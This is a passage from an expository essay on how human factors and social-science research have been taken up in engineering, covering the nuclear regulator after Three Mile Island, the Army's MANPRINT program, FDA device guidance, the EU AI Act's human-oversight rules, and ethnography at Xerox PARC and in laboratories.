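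Human factors researchers came to accept cognitive psychology, which the field's leading researchers had disliked in the 1980s. In 1996 their society formed a technical group on cognitive engineering and decision making, which quickly became the society's largest. By 2005 the society also had a thriving group on models of human performance, founded by Pew, who had chaired the program of the first CHI conference, and Wayne Gray, who had modeled NYNEX's telephone operators. This group's members still mostly studied people who had to use the equipment they were given.

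## Laws and contracts that require human factors work

Reactor operators, soldiers and nurses have to use the equipment their employers give them, so its makers have little commercial reason to study these users. Governments have sometimes given makers a reason through a mandate, meaning a law, regulation or contract term that requires an organization to do behavioral work or act on it. The psychologists at Wright Field had no mandate, and engineers could go 20 years without adopting their altimeter.

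### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened and then failed to close. KMUW's *The Human Factor* (2013) explains that the control room indicator showed the state of the solenoid that controlled the valve, not the position of the valve. The solenoid had received the signal to close, so the operators believed the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also misjudged how much water was left and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

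*Three Mile Island* (1980), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, compared eight investigations of the accident. Most investigators blamed a combination of failed equipment, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had known of many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. The NRC hired the Essex Corporation to examine the control room. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) reported the results. Essex thought that the industry's written procedures had "not progressed out of the stone age".

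Other plants had the same faults. Hopkins, Snyder and colleagues (1982) reported in *Critical Human Factors Issues in Nuclear Power Regulation* that nobody in the industry, including the NRC, the utilities, the reactor manufacturers and the firms that designed the plants, had employed a career human factors professional before the accident. They were writing for the Human Factors Society, whose members stood to gain from new jobs. But the NRC commissioned and published the report, and its own officials later said that their human factors work began with the accident.

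The NRC responded with its 1980 action plan, which required utilities to review their control rooms and correct design faults in areas such as layout, alarms and lighting. Training also improved quickly. GAO's *Problems and Delays Overshadow NRC's Initial Success in Improving Reactor Operators' Capabilities* (1982) reports that the first measures, which utilities adopted within two years, made plants safer in the short term.

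Too few qualified people were available to meet the new demand. Hopkins and colleagues found that by 1982 many human factors programs in the NRC and the industry were badly designed, had unqualified staff and "produced relatively useless results". Some organizations had given a control engineer the title of human factors specialist. The NRC had also put people without human factors training in key positions, and Hopkins and colleagues wanted the agency to replace the branch chiefs of its Division of Human Factors Safety.

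### The research that the regulator cut

The NRC divided its human factors work between two offices. The reactor regulation office reviewed plants and procedures, and the research office paid for studies, mostly by outside contractors. The first row of figures below comes from Hopkins and colleagues, and the rest come from transcripts of official meetings in NRC's *Human Factors Subcommittee* (1988) and NRC (1993).

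| Date | Human factors at the NRC |
|---|---|
| Before March 1979 | No career human factors professionals |
| 1981 | The research office begins human factors research |
| 1985 | It ends this research, except for work on human reliability |
| April 1987 | It sets up a new human factors branch |
| March 1988 | Eight professionals work on the research, three of them with degrees in psychology or human factors. The reactor regulation office has about nine human factors professionals |
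| November 1993 | Ten project managers, most with a human factors background, oversee 51 projects, with about $6 million a year planned |

In 1988 the head of the responsible research division attributed the 1985 decision to budget cuts. In 1993 another official added that several projects had been finished. Annual research funding had averaged about $2.3 million, but it fell below $1 million while outside experts were assessing what research the NRC needed.

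The NRC cut its studies of displays, procedures and training but kept its research on human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that an operator will make a particular error. Hopkins and colleagues had recommended reducing this research to little more than monitoring other people's work, because nobody had validated the probabilities and doing so would be infeasible in practice. But human reliability analysis had the advantage of producing numbers that engineers could use in the calculations of overall plant risk they already made. David Ward, an engineer who advised the NRC, complained in 1988 that some commissioners had thought they still had a human factors program because this work continued. He estimated that over 15 years the agency had spent several hundred million dollars on risk calculations and perhaps $20 million on human factors research.

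The outside experts were a panel of 14 appointed by the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. Their 1988 report says that people can treat an accident as a situational surprise, which they can handle with what they already know, or as a fundamental surprise, which shows that their picture of the world was wrong. The panel thought that the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had begun to react in the second way but had then settled for "purely technical solutions to human problems", improving control rooms while paying too little attention to management, maintenance, shift work and the effects of regulation itself.

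In NRC's *Briefing on NAS Human Factor Recommendations* (1988), the panel's chair, Neville Moray, told the commissioners that good staff had been "scattered to the winds" and that it would be hard to persuade others that the new program would last. Consulting firms that had worked on the earlier research had told him they would probably not bid again. He also said that if the regulator ignored human factors, utilities would conclude that they could too. The panel therefore preferred a small, lasting program to a large one that might stop.

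Moray also told the commissioners that some problems required no research, although a panel asked what research is needed will usually recommend more. Psychologists already knew a good deal about which shift schedules work well, yet nuclear plants used a very wide variety of schedules. The NRC had sponsored about 125 human factors reports since 1979, but the panel could find no database for searching them.

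By 1989, the NRC said it was addressing all of the panel's applicable recommendations. But in 1993 its research on organizations, which the panel had especially wanted, was at an impasse. The researchers had been trying to convert the quality of a plant's management into a number for the risk calculation, and this had proved very expensive. By then, all the NRC's human factors researchers were working on requests from its other offices. This put them in a service role, answering questions that another discipline had already framed. Moray had warned that urgent requests of this kind would crowd out longer studies.

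### MANPRINT and the Comanche helicopter

The US Army used contracts instead of safety regulation. Some of its weapons were hard for soldiers to use. The first version of the Stinger antiaircraft missile, for example, took too long to aim and fire. In the 1980s the Army created the Manpower and Personnel Integration program, or MANPRINT. As *Making MANPRINT Count in the Acquisition Process* explains, the program aimed to bring six subjects into the development of equipment: human factors engineering, manpower (how many soldiers a system needs), personnel (what kind of soldiers it needs), training, system safety and health hazards.

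The Comanche, a reconnaissance and light attack helicopter, was the program's showpiece. *Human Factors Integration* (Booher, 1997) describes how the requirement worked. When the Army chose a contractor, MANPRINT and training together carried 17.5 percent of the weight, as much as reliability and logistics and half as much as technical merit. Earlier programs had scattered these subjects under other headings. The Army announced the weights when it invited bids, so companies knew they could lose the contract over MANPRINT or training. It also sent pilots and mechanics to work at the winning contractor's plant, which sped up the approval of changes. In one case, the two sides agreed on a new rotor design in 30 days instead of the usual 12 months.

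The work influenced how many pilots the aircraft would have. The Army had hoped for one. Researchers modeled the planned missions and counted the moments when the crew would have more to do than they could manage. Without automation, there were 263 such moments for one pilot and 43 for two. Automation reduced these to 10 for one pilot and none for two. The Army chose two seats, although this meant 12 percent more maintenance work.

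Smaller changes followed. Reporting a group of targets took 34 steps in an older helicopter and five in the Comanche. The first rotor blade designed by the contractor, Boeing-Sikorsky, met the government's specifications, but the company's MANPRINT and logistics staff thought the blade would be hard to maintain and transport. They persuaded the company to redesign it, which took 395 extra hours. In all, Boeing-Sikorsky attributed 500 design improvements to MANPRINT.

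The program's supporters also claimed that it would save $3.29 billion over 20 years, prevent 91 deaths and avoid 116 disabling injuries. The people who calculated these figures were not independent. Booher, writing under an Army contract, took them from a 1995 report based on records kept by Boeing-Sikorsky and the Army's Comanche office. The report's lead author, James Minninger, had been the Comanche program's assistant manager for MANPRINT, according to *Army manpower estimate expert brings Human Systems Integration, veteran knowledge*.

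The method was a bigger problem than the authorship because the calculation compared the Comanche with the two older helicopters it would replace, not with a Comanche designed without MANPRINT. Some of the savings attributed to MANPRINT may therefore have come from better engines, newer materials or other departments' work on reliability. Booher acknowledged that the analysts could not always separate these effects. Nobody could check the forecast against experience, because the Army canceled the Comanche in February 2004 after spending about $8 billion, as *Comanche Grounded* (2004) reports.

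The Apache, an attack helicopter already in service, offers more convincing evidence of uptake. Its seats collapse in a crash to absorb energy. In the design for a new version, brackets beside the seats would have blocked this movement. The MANPRINT team had the brackets changed for less than $10,000. The financial claims are again weaker than the engineering. The manufacturer estimated that five such corrections would save $16.8 million, and Booher multiplied this by 16 to cover all 80 corrections the team had made. That assumes the five were typical, but a chart in the same report labels them "high payoff".

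### What a medical device manufacturer submits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices can be sold, so it is well placed to ask about their users. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) reports that for years the agency asked some manufacturers for human factors information without making clear which devices needed testing. On May 29, 2026, the FDA published guidance that sorts submissions into three categories, and it began applying the guidance on August 1. Agency staff explained the system at a public meeting, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026).

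The sorting depends mainly on critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could seriously harm someone.

| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer submits | FDA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change leaves the interface, users, uses, setting, training and labeling as they were | A conclusion and a short summary | A better algorithm for detecting lesions, with the same screen |
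| 2 | The device has no new or affected critical tasks, or there is a good reason not to submit new tests | A detailed rationale as well | A larger reservoir for an implanted drug pump |
| 3 | Critical tasks are involved and new tests are needed | A full report, with an analysis of what users could do wrong, earlier evaluations and the results of a validation test | A touchscreen with new menus for programming that pump |

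In a validation test, people who represent the intended users perform the critical tasks with the final design, under realistic conditions. The FDA's 2016 guidance on methods recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a pump for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. By the formula Nielsen used for small usability tests, 15 nurses have a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of revealing at least once an error that a tenth of nurses would make, but only a 14 percent chance if one nurse in a hundred would make it. A test that reveals no errors therefore can't rule out rare ones, which is one reason the FDA also wants manufacturers to work through each task and consider how it could go wrong.

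Validation comes at the end of design. Computer companies in the 1970s usually ignored what their testers found at that stage, but a medical device manufacturer has more reason to act on the findings because the FDA can refuse or delay its product. The manufacturer also has a reason to test early, since failing validation is expensive and the full report must describe the earlier evaluations.

The guidance is a set of recommendations. A separate regulation on quality management requires manufacturers to validate their designs and keep records. At the meeting, FDA staff confirmed that the categories determine what a manufacturer submits, not how good its testing has to be.

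### Does a mandate produce more than paperwork?

Critics of mandates object that an organization can satisfy a rule by producing documents. The useless nuclear programs of 1982 support this objection, as does the NRC's 1995 plan for its work on human performance. The NRC's advisers described the plan as more a catalog of activities already under way than a plan (NRC, 1998), and it had no systematic way of setting priorities. A mandate can also create an office that has to justify its existence, which may be why MANPRINT's supporters produced precise estimates of savings from a doubtful comparison.

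A common argument for mandates is that without them, organizations cut human factors work first. The NRC's experience in 1985 supports this. Two of the agency's offices faced the same budget pressure. The reactor regulation office, whose staff reviewed plants under the new requirements, continued its human factors work, while the research office dropped nearly all of its own. One agency's decision can't establish a general rule, and some of the research projects had already finished. But the reviews have also continued. *Translating Human Factors Research to Regulatory Guidance in the Nuclear Industry* (2025) describes the NRC's human factors staff as still checking control room designs and modifications.

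However, a legal requirement may not be enough to get the work done. A law that took effect in 1983 required the NRC to issue rules or guidance on training nuclear plant workers. Its staff drafted rules, but the industry offered to have 610 training programs ready for accreditation by its own institute within two years if the NRC held off on issuing them. The NRC agreed in March 1985 and issued a policy statement instead. It did not publish final regulations until April 26, 1993, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*, which credits them with improving safety. The industry's programs may have improved training in the meantime, but for ten years utilities had no specific rule to comply with.

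The mandates that changed designs were tied to a decision the engineers' employer cared about. Boeing-Sikorsky could lose a contract, and a pump manufacturer can lose months of sales. Both also had to do human factors work, or at least plan it, before the design was final. The nuclear reviews came after the plants were built, so labels and alarms were easier to change than the division of work between operators and machines.

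### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Unlike the voluntary commitments that AI companies have made, this requirement is binding. High-risk systems include those that help to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety functions in machinery. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a behavioral problem that the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

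Psychologists have studied this tendency for decades. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events the aid failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than people without one. Some also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. If they are right, warning overseers about automation bias will not be enough to make their oversight effective.

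Excessive distrust causes errors too. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment scored lower than the AI model they were questioning. Since each question had only two possible answers, they must have rejected the model's correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones.

This becomes harder to avoid as systems improve. Suppose that a system makes errors in a share e of cases, and that an overseer catches a share c of those errors but wrongly overrules a share f of the correct answers. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

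c × e > f × (1 − e)

If a system is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, an overseer who catches half the errors will correct one. But if they also overrule 2 percent of the 98 correct answers, they add about two errors, raising the total from two to about three. Oversight may still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much more harmful than those it adds, or if people affected by a decision are entitled to have a person consider it. But a company can't tell whether oversight reduces or increases its errors without measuring how often overseers catch wrong answers and how often they overrule correct ones.

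Article 14 doesn't explicitly require that measurement. A company could run a test much like the FDA's. Representative overseers would review a set of cases that includes known errors, and the company would count the errors they catch and the correct outputs they overrule. Overseers' confidence would be a poor substitute, since *Looks Fine to Me* found that confidence didn't indicate whether people had missed defects.

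The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

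## Social scientists observing inside engineering organizations

A manufacturer that tests a drug pump for the FDA starts from a list of the tasks its users perform. Anthropologists and sociologists who watched people at work often found that such lists were incomplete. Their main method, ethnography, is to spend a long time with a group, watching and asking questions, and then write an account of how the group's activities make sense to its members. An experimenter decides beforehand what participants will do and what to measure, whereas an ethnographer can discover an activity that nobody thought to measure. But ethnographers usually produce long descriptions instead of numbers, and engineers have often struggled to use these descriptions.

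### The copier with built-in help

Around 1980, customers complained that a large new Xerox copier, the 8200, was "too complicated". Its advertisements showed a figure in a scientist's white coat and promised that users only had to press the green start button. Customer service managers traveled from Rochester, New York, to ask PARC for advice. Lucy Suchman, who had come to PARC in 1979 as a doctoral student in anthropology, wanted to know what experiences had led customers to complain.

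Suchman first watched new users in offices for about 20 hours. They were visibly confused, but she admits in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) that she was too, and she decided she needed video to work out what was going wrong. She and her colleagues installed a copier at PARC and filmed their coworkers trying to use it. Some were eminent computer scientists, and they struggled too, so a lack of technical ability could not explain the complaints.

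Meanwhile, other researchers at PARC built a help system for the copier. It was an expert system, a program that applies stored rules about a specialized subject. The user answered on-screen questions about the original and the copies they wanted, and the program selected a plan, or series of steps, for the job. It then displayed the instructions a few at a time. To choose what to display next, it worked backward from the last step of the plan until it found what still had to be done, so it could skip steps whose results were still in place from an earlier job. Its sensors could detect that someone had closed a cover, put paper in the feeder or pressed a button, but not what the person had read, said or intended.

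Suchman filmed a second series of sessions with people using this system. In those she describes, two people worked together, so their conversation revealed what they thought was happening. She set out each session in columns that separated what the machine could detect from what it could not. In one session, the users wanted four copies of a three-page document. On older copiers, people had to place pages on the glass one at a time, but this copier took the whole stack at once.

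| What the users did and intended | What the machine detected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Put in page 1, planning to copy each page separately | Paper in the feeder | The screen told them to press Start |
| Pressed Start to get four copies of page 1 | Start pressed | The copier made four copies, and the screen told them to remove the originals |
| Took out page 1 | Feeder empty | The screen told them to remove the copies |
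| Put in page 2 and waited for the next instruction | Paper in the feeder | The screen told them to remove the originals |

The users were now waiting for permission to copy page 2, while the program could not continue until they emptied the feeder. They had made their mistake at the first step, but the next displays seemed to confirm that they were doing well. Suchman calls this a garden path. The instructions on the screen were to load all the pages, but the users showed no sign of having read this, probably because they thought they already knew what to do.

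She also found that users sometimes thought something had failed when it hadn't. Another pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier first had to make a single loose copy, which they would then feed in to make the five. When only one copy came out, they thought something had failed. They had done everything correctly, so the program had no error to detect and offered no help.

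A knowledgeable person standing beside the users would have caught the first mistake when one of them asked, "So it made four of the first?" Suchman granted that an engineer could easily add a check for that error, but she expected other versions of the problem to be harder to test for.

The designers had assumed that users who followed the program's instructions were following its plan, and that the plan was enough to interpret what they did. Suchman argued that people use plans to orient themselves and, afterward, to explain what they did, but that a plan leaves out most of the work of carrying it out. She compared a plan to a shopping list, which doesn't specify which aisle to try first or how to choose between brands. She thought this vagueness was useful because people have to adapt to circumstances they can't foresee.

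This criticism applies less to the PARC psychologists' user models, which covered only people who already knew a correct method. Suchman studied people who were still looking for one. Her recordings show, step by step, how a breakdown can happen when the user and the program each respond sensibly to what they can detect. They can't show how often such breakdowns happen in offices, and she describes the study as "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded edition of her book.

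### What Xerox did with the study

UX Magazine's *Busting the Myth of the Giant Green Button* points out that the copiers in Suchman's study already had a big green button. According to a popular story, Xerox's engineers invented it after watching her video. In 2005, a *Business Week* reporter asked Suchman about the story, and she replied that she had actually questioned whether the button worked as promised. The reporter then asked for one clear example of a product that her work had improved. Suchman's account of the exchange, in *Anthropology as ‘Brand’* (2007), ends with that request.

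Her findings did have a practical consequence, but mostly for the people who sold copiers rather than the engineers. She concluded that people have to work out how to use any unfamiliar machine, however good its interface. Xerox should therefore have stopped advertising the copier as self-explanatory and told customers to allow time for learning. Only the people selling copiers could make that change, and they had little reason to.

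Xerox kept employing anthropologists. Its interest had begun in 1976, when the computer scientist Jeff Rulifson became dissatisfied with consultants' models of office work. He thought the models covered only one person and a machine, and left out how people worked together. He hired an anthropology student, Eleanor Wynn, and the next summer sent three more into Xerox sales offices for six weeks. According to Suchman's *Consuming Anthropology*, Rulifson boasted that the best Xerox's chief competitor had done was "an industrial psychologist". The sales office managers were wary, but they found it hard to refuse because their superiors had recommended the project.

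In 1989 Suchman started a research group at PARC with four anthropologists and two computer scientists. In the mid-1990s the group spent two years with civil engineers at California's transportation department, studying how they used their project files and building a document system that they could try in their daily work. Neither side paid the other, though some Xerox managers thought the department should have paid. Szymanski and Whalen write that later, more applied studies contributed to successful projects such as Eureka, a system for sharing repair tips among Xerox technicians. Whalen helped lead those studies and so had a stake in their reputation.

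Xerox paid the anthropologists' salaries and could stop whenever it chose. Suchman thinks the critical question may be who employs the researcher. She compares the corporate anthropologist to a reporter embedded with the military, who gains access but may find it harder to ask critical questions. She adds that even embedded reporters are not usually on the military's payroll. She believes companies' growing interest in managing "culture" during the 1990s helped reduce the room for critical anthropology at PARC.

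### Paper strips in air traffic control

In the late 1980s, sociologists at Lancaster University in England studied how air traffic controllers worked. *Control Rooms* names Dave Randall and Richard Harper as the fieldworkers. They belonged to a mixed team led by the sociologist John Hughes and the computer scientist Ian Sommerville. British public research councils paid for some of the early work.

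Controllers kept track of each flight on a paper strip printed with details such as its call sign, route and expected times. They arranged the strips in racks, wrote instructions on them, and pushed one out of line to show that a flight needed attention. The fieldworkers noticed that placing a new strip by hand made the controller look at the traffic the flight would join. Colleagues could also see the state of the airspace from the rack at a glance. Having a computer sort the strips would have saved time, but it could also have removed a safety check that was on nobody's list of tasks. A software designer might easily miss this and see the strips as a slow database, and a timing experiment would have counted the seconds spent arranging them as waste.

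The team found it hard to turn such observations into design advice. *Faltering from Ethnography to Design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992) distinguishes ethnography for sociology from ethnography for designers. Sociologists usually try to describe how people work without judging it, but designers have to judge, because every new system preserves some practices and ends others. The fieldworkers could explain why handling paper strips was useful, but their observations alone could not show whether dragging an electronic strip across a screen would be as useful, or whether better information would make up for what was lost.

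The computer scientists responded by involving the sociologists directly. *Cooperative Systems Design* (Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues, 1994) describes how sociologists helped analyze what controllers needed from a flight information system. The team then built a prototype of the controllers' screen. The prototype probably made disagreements easier to settle, since the sociologists could point to specific features that would get in a controller's way. But building a research prototype is a much smaller commitment than replacing the equipment at a working control center.

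Anderson, another sociologist who took part in the air traffic control research, thought that designers had turned to ethnography mainly because they were disappointed with the usual ways of working out what a system should do. He complained that ethnographers often failed to explain how they had chosen to engage with design, which left much of their work "promissory". Sharrock and Hughes (2023) conclude that designers need a fuller and often more detailed account of the activity they are designing for, and have little use for the theories that divide ethnographers. Leaving out these theories makes fieldwork easier to use, but it also gives engineers reason to ask why they need a sociologist to do it.

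### Is it just common sense?

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe encountered that question during fieldwork in laboratories that built expert systems. Software developers called knowledge engineers usually built these systems by interviewing a specialist, such as a doctor, and turning the answers into rules. Forsythe's *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense* (1999) describes how ethnography became an accepted skill in software design, and how growing numbers of people with no training in anthropology began to try it. Many thought it required only talking to people and keeping one's eyes open. Ghostweather's *Invisible Work, a Short Essay* (2005) points out the irony that ethnographers, who had drawn attention to other people's overlooked work, now had their own overlooked.

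Forsythe mainly objected that people's descriptions of their work differ from what they do. An ethnographer learns to compare the two and to question assumptions that everyone present shares. A knowledge engineer who only interviews an expert may record an idealized version of the job, and the resulting program will fail wherever real practice differs from it. For example, an air traffic controller asked to list their duties might well not mention glancing at the rack while placing a strip.

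Forsythe was defending her own profession, and some useful observation does not require an anthropologist. Dick Granda, a psychologist, made IBM's computers easier to install after watching customers, though people struggling with cables are easy to notice. Training matters more when the observer and the people being observed take the same things for granted, as doctors and the medically trained builders of a diagnostic program may do. A manager who believes fieldwork is common sense also has no reason to hire a specialist or to accept a specialist's conclusions over an engineer's.

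### Implications for design

By the early 2000s, ethnographic papers at the main conference on human-computer interaction usually ended with a section called "implications for design". Nova (2006) quotes Paul Dourish's remark, in *Implications for design and ethnographical studies in HCI*, that papers without one tended to get negative reviews. Dourish (2006) argued in *Implications for Design* that this was the wrong way to judge papers, because it treated ethnography as a method for collecting requirements, when its value often lay in changing how designers understood a problem. A hurried list of recommendations could also be a paper's weakest part, since the ethnographer might know little about what was technically possible.

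Suchman's study shows what such a list can miss. She could have recommended clearer wording on the screen, and users might have made fewer mistakes, but her larger contribution was to give the copier's designers a new question. They had been asking how a program could recognize what the user was doing. After reading her transcripts, they could also ask how users would find out when the program got this wrong.

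An engineer could reasonably reply that a new question does not help much when the design is due next month. Engineers have to choose between specific options, and an ethnographer who has spent a year with the users can judge better than they can which option would cause trouble. If the ethnographer won't recommend one, the engineers will have to guess or ignore the study.

Dourish (2007) answered part of this objection in a follow-up that used classic anthropological studies to show what such studies could offer designers. Nova (2007), in *Implications for Design*, quotes Dourish's argument that ethnographers have no more duty to address design in every paper than designers have to address ethnography. Both groups share responsibility for producing results designers can use, which is fair but works only if they meet. At Lancaster they worked on the same project, but an engineer who finds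 a paper in conference proceedings has nobody to question.

Ethnographers can have the same difficulty with their own work. One software developer (inkdroid, 2017) had struggled to find concrete implications for design in a field study he had coauthored. He was relieved to read a later book by Dourish and Genevieve Bell, which says that ethnography can instead provide new concepts and questions. These can be valuable, but their effects are hard to trace. An ethnographer's work may change how an engineer thinks about a problem and lead to a better decision two years later without anyone noticing the connection. Meanwhile, the ethnographer's manager has to justify the cost.

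### Inside nanotechnology and synthetic biology laboratories

From the early 2000s, American science policy brought social scientists into laboratories for a different purpose. Lawmakers wanted publicly funded researchers to consider, early in their work, how new technologies could affect society. The decisions that mattered were now scientists' choices about what to study and how, rather than engineers' choices about product design.

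Ana Viseu spent three years as the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility, where researchers make and study extremely small structures, and at the national network it belonged to. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the network and the facility employed her, so she depended on an organization she was supposed to influence. She describes her role as observing without disturbing anyone. In *Caring for nanotechnology*, Viseu (2015) interprets this as a kind of care work, in which institutions made social scientists mainly responsible for looking after nanotechnology's place in society. She called it "a task designed to fail" in an abstract for one of the University of Vienna's *Vienna STS Talks*.

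The law and the funding had created a job for a social scientist, but apparently did not require anyone else to act on her findings. Boeing-Sikorsky, by contrast, could have lost the Comanche contract over human factors. Viseu mainly describes what the facility expected of her, and does not claim that she redirected its research.

The anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wanted a much larger role. In 2006 they joined the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), which the biologist Jay Keasling led from the University of California, Berkeley. Synthetic biologists try to design living organisms from standard genetic parts, much as engineers build circuits. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* reports that the NSF, which funded SynBERC, asked the pair to design a new way for social scientists to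 work with biologists. "Human Practices" became one of SynBERC's main research areas. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett wrote that collaboration required "more than observation and advice". They wanted ethicists, anthropologists and biologists to work on shared problems from the start.

The biologists did not reciprocate. In a German review of Rabinow and Bennett's later book about the experience, Bundschuh notes that everyone assumed the social scientists would learn biology, but nobody expected the biologists to learn social science. Rabinow and Bennett concluded that a collaboration with such unequal power would almost certainly fail without fundamental changes. Rabinow resigned in the summer of 2010. According to GMWatch's *Lab fight raises US security issues*, a repost of a 2011 news story, he did so amid complaints that the center was doing too little to prevent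 a biological disaster.

The NSF controlled the center's money and Keasling controlled its management, so the anthropologists had little leverage apart from leaving. Their complaints about safety suggest that they had not changed the laboratories' decisions as much as they wanted, although Rabinow and Bennett's book gives only their side. Their ambition may have made the conflict more likely, because they were asking for a say in what counted as good research, whereas the psychologists at Wright Field had stayed out of the engineers' area of expertise.

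Erik Fisher's program, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), was less demanding. Fisher and Guston led the NSF grant to Arizona State University that funded it (Fisher and Guston, 2012, *STIR*). The program placed social scientists and humanities scholars in laboratories for regular, structured conversations about decisions that the scientists were already making. If a doctoral student is choosing a catalyst, for example, the visitor asks what the options are, what considerations bear on the choice and what might follow from each option. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a recent STIR study, describes three stages. At first, social considerations influence the student's choice without the student realizing it. The student then becomes aware of them, and may finally take them into account deliberately, for example by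 choosing a catalyst that is safer to dispose of.

The visitors did not tell scientists what to decide, and they did not depend on the host laboratory for funding. The scientists could stop cooperating without losing a grant. Many scientists liked the arrangement. One thought it could be part of "each and every Ph.D. project", according to the NSF's record of the project, reproduced on Grantome. A program report from CSPO, the Arizona State center that hosted the work, describes changes in what scientists said and did. According to a profile of Fisher by Research Media, some adjusted their research practices to take account of social and ethical considerations.

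Fisher's program therefore has better evidence of uptake than the other two, but most of that evidence comes from the program itself. The method also works better for decisions an individual scientist can make, such as which material to use, than for decisions about whether a project should exist. Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein acknowledge in *From Affect to Action* that people tend to treat social scientists in laboratories as either "adversarial outsiders or co-opted insiders". A social scientist who wants the laboratory's scientists to keep talking to them has a reason to avoid seeming adversarial.

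Larger changes have sometimes required outside pressure. Wynne, commenting on this kind of work, attributes a shift in research on genetically modified organisms chiefly to the public controversy that ran from about 1996 to 2004, during which protesters destroyed publicly funded field trials. He says social scientists took part in the shift, mainly by interpreting the issues for the public.

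## Shared language, credit and the costs of interdisciplinary teams

Rabinow and Bennett's partnership with biologists broke down, but other groups with much less in common have worked together for years. Historians and sociologists of science have proposed several explanations for how they do it, which differ on whom a project should hire and what it should build first. Other researchers have measured the output and drawbacks of interdisciplinary teams.

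### Trading zones

Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders cooperate every day, though they often disagree about what exists and what counts as proof. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, asked how this is possible if, as the philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued, scientists with different theories mean different things by a word such as "mass" and so can't fully translate each other's claims. His *Trading Zone* borrows an answer from anthropologists who study trade between cultures. In one Colombian valley, landowners and the peasants who buy eggs from them agree on the price, even though the landowners regard money as neutral capital and some of the peasants believe that a secretly baptized banknote will come back to its owner and bring other notes with it.

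A trading zone is a setting where groups coordinate their actions without sharing a wider view of the world. Groups that trade regularly often develop a pidgin, a simplified language for limited purposes. If the pidgin grows rich enough for children to learn as their first language, linguists call it a creole.

Galison's main example is the Radiation Laboratory, which opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1940 to develop radar. It divided its space by radar component instead of by profession. An electrical engineer who had recorded sound for a film studio shared a corner with a physicist from Yale. One experimenter thought this arrangement spread knowledge faster than seminars, which left out too much, or written reports, which were "either too detailed or simply unread".

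The theorist Julian Schwinger worked on a radar problem that neither physicists nor engineers could handle alone. Radar uses microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of an ordinary electrical component, so the energy leaks away and engineers' usual circuit calculations fail. Physicists could describe the fields exactly with Maxwell's equations, but solving them again for every bend and junction in a pipe was impractical. Schwinger adapted an old engineering technique, the equivalent circuit. The physicist works out an imaginary arrangement of ordinary components that produces the same measurable voltages and currents as the real junction. An engineer can then calculate with this circuit and ignore the fields inside the junction.

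The physicists learned from the collaboration too. After the war, Schwinger faced a similar difficulty in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, because nobody could calculate what happened at arbitrarily high energies. He put the unknown details into a few quantities that experiments could measure, and later said the radar work had suggested this approach.

According to Galison, a pidgin can also be written down on purpose. In the early 1960s, two theorists wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory, with rules for calculating in the volume for experimenters and proofs in the one for theorists. Kieras's guide to the keystroke-level model resembles the experimenters' volume because a designer can add up times for keystrokes and pauses without learning the psychology behind them.

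The Radiation Laboratory also had a war to win and a great deal of money, and Galison doesn't compare it with a laboratory that lacked a common language. *Large-scale innovative projects as temporary trading zones* argues that large, unusual projects practically require people to create such a language, but it relies on the same example. A common notation also doesn't guarantee that the information people exchange is sound. For example, the NRC's estimates of operator error fitted into engineers' risk calculations although nobody had validated the estimates.

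### Boundary objects

Cooperation can also depend on things people share. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a sugar heiress and amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, staff and expeditions. She wanted a record of California's animals before farms and towns displaced them. Her director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped scientists would take them seriously, the university wanted prestige, and trappers wanted money.

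Grinnell needed precise information from all of them, so he standardized the methods rather than trying to interest them in his theory. Collectors preserved each animal in a prescribed way and noted where and when they had caught it, which required no knowledge of evolutionary biology. The rules, as Star and Griesemer put it, covered "how" and left out "why", and they had to be simple enough for someone camping in the wilderness to follow. Trappers were the hardest to train, and Alexander complained that they could hardly be persuaded to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

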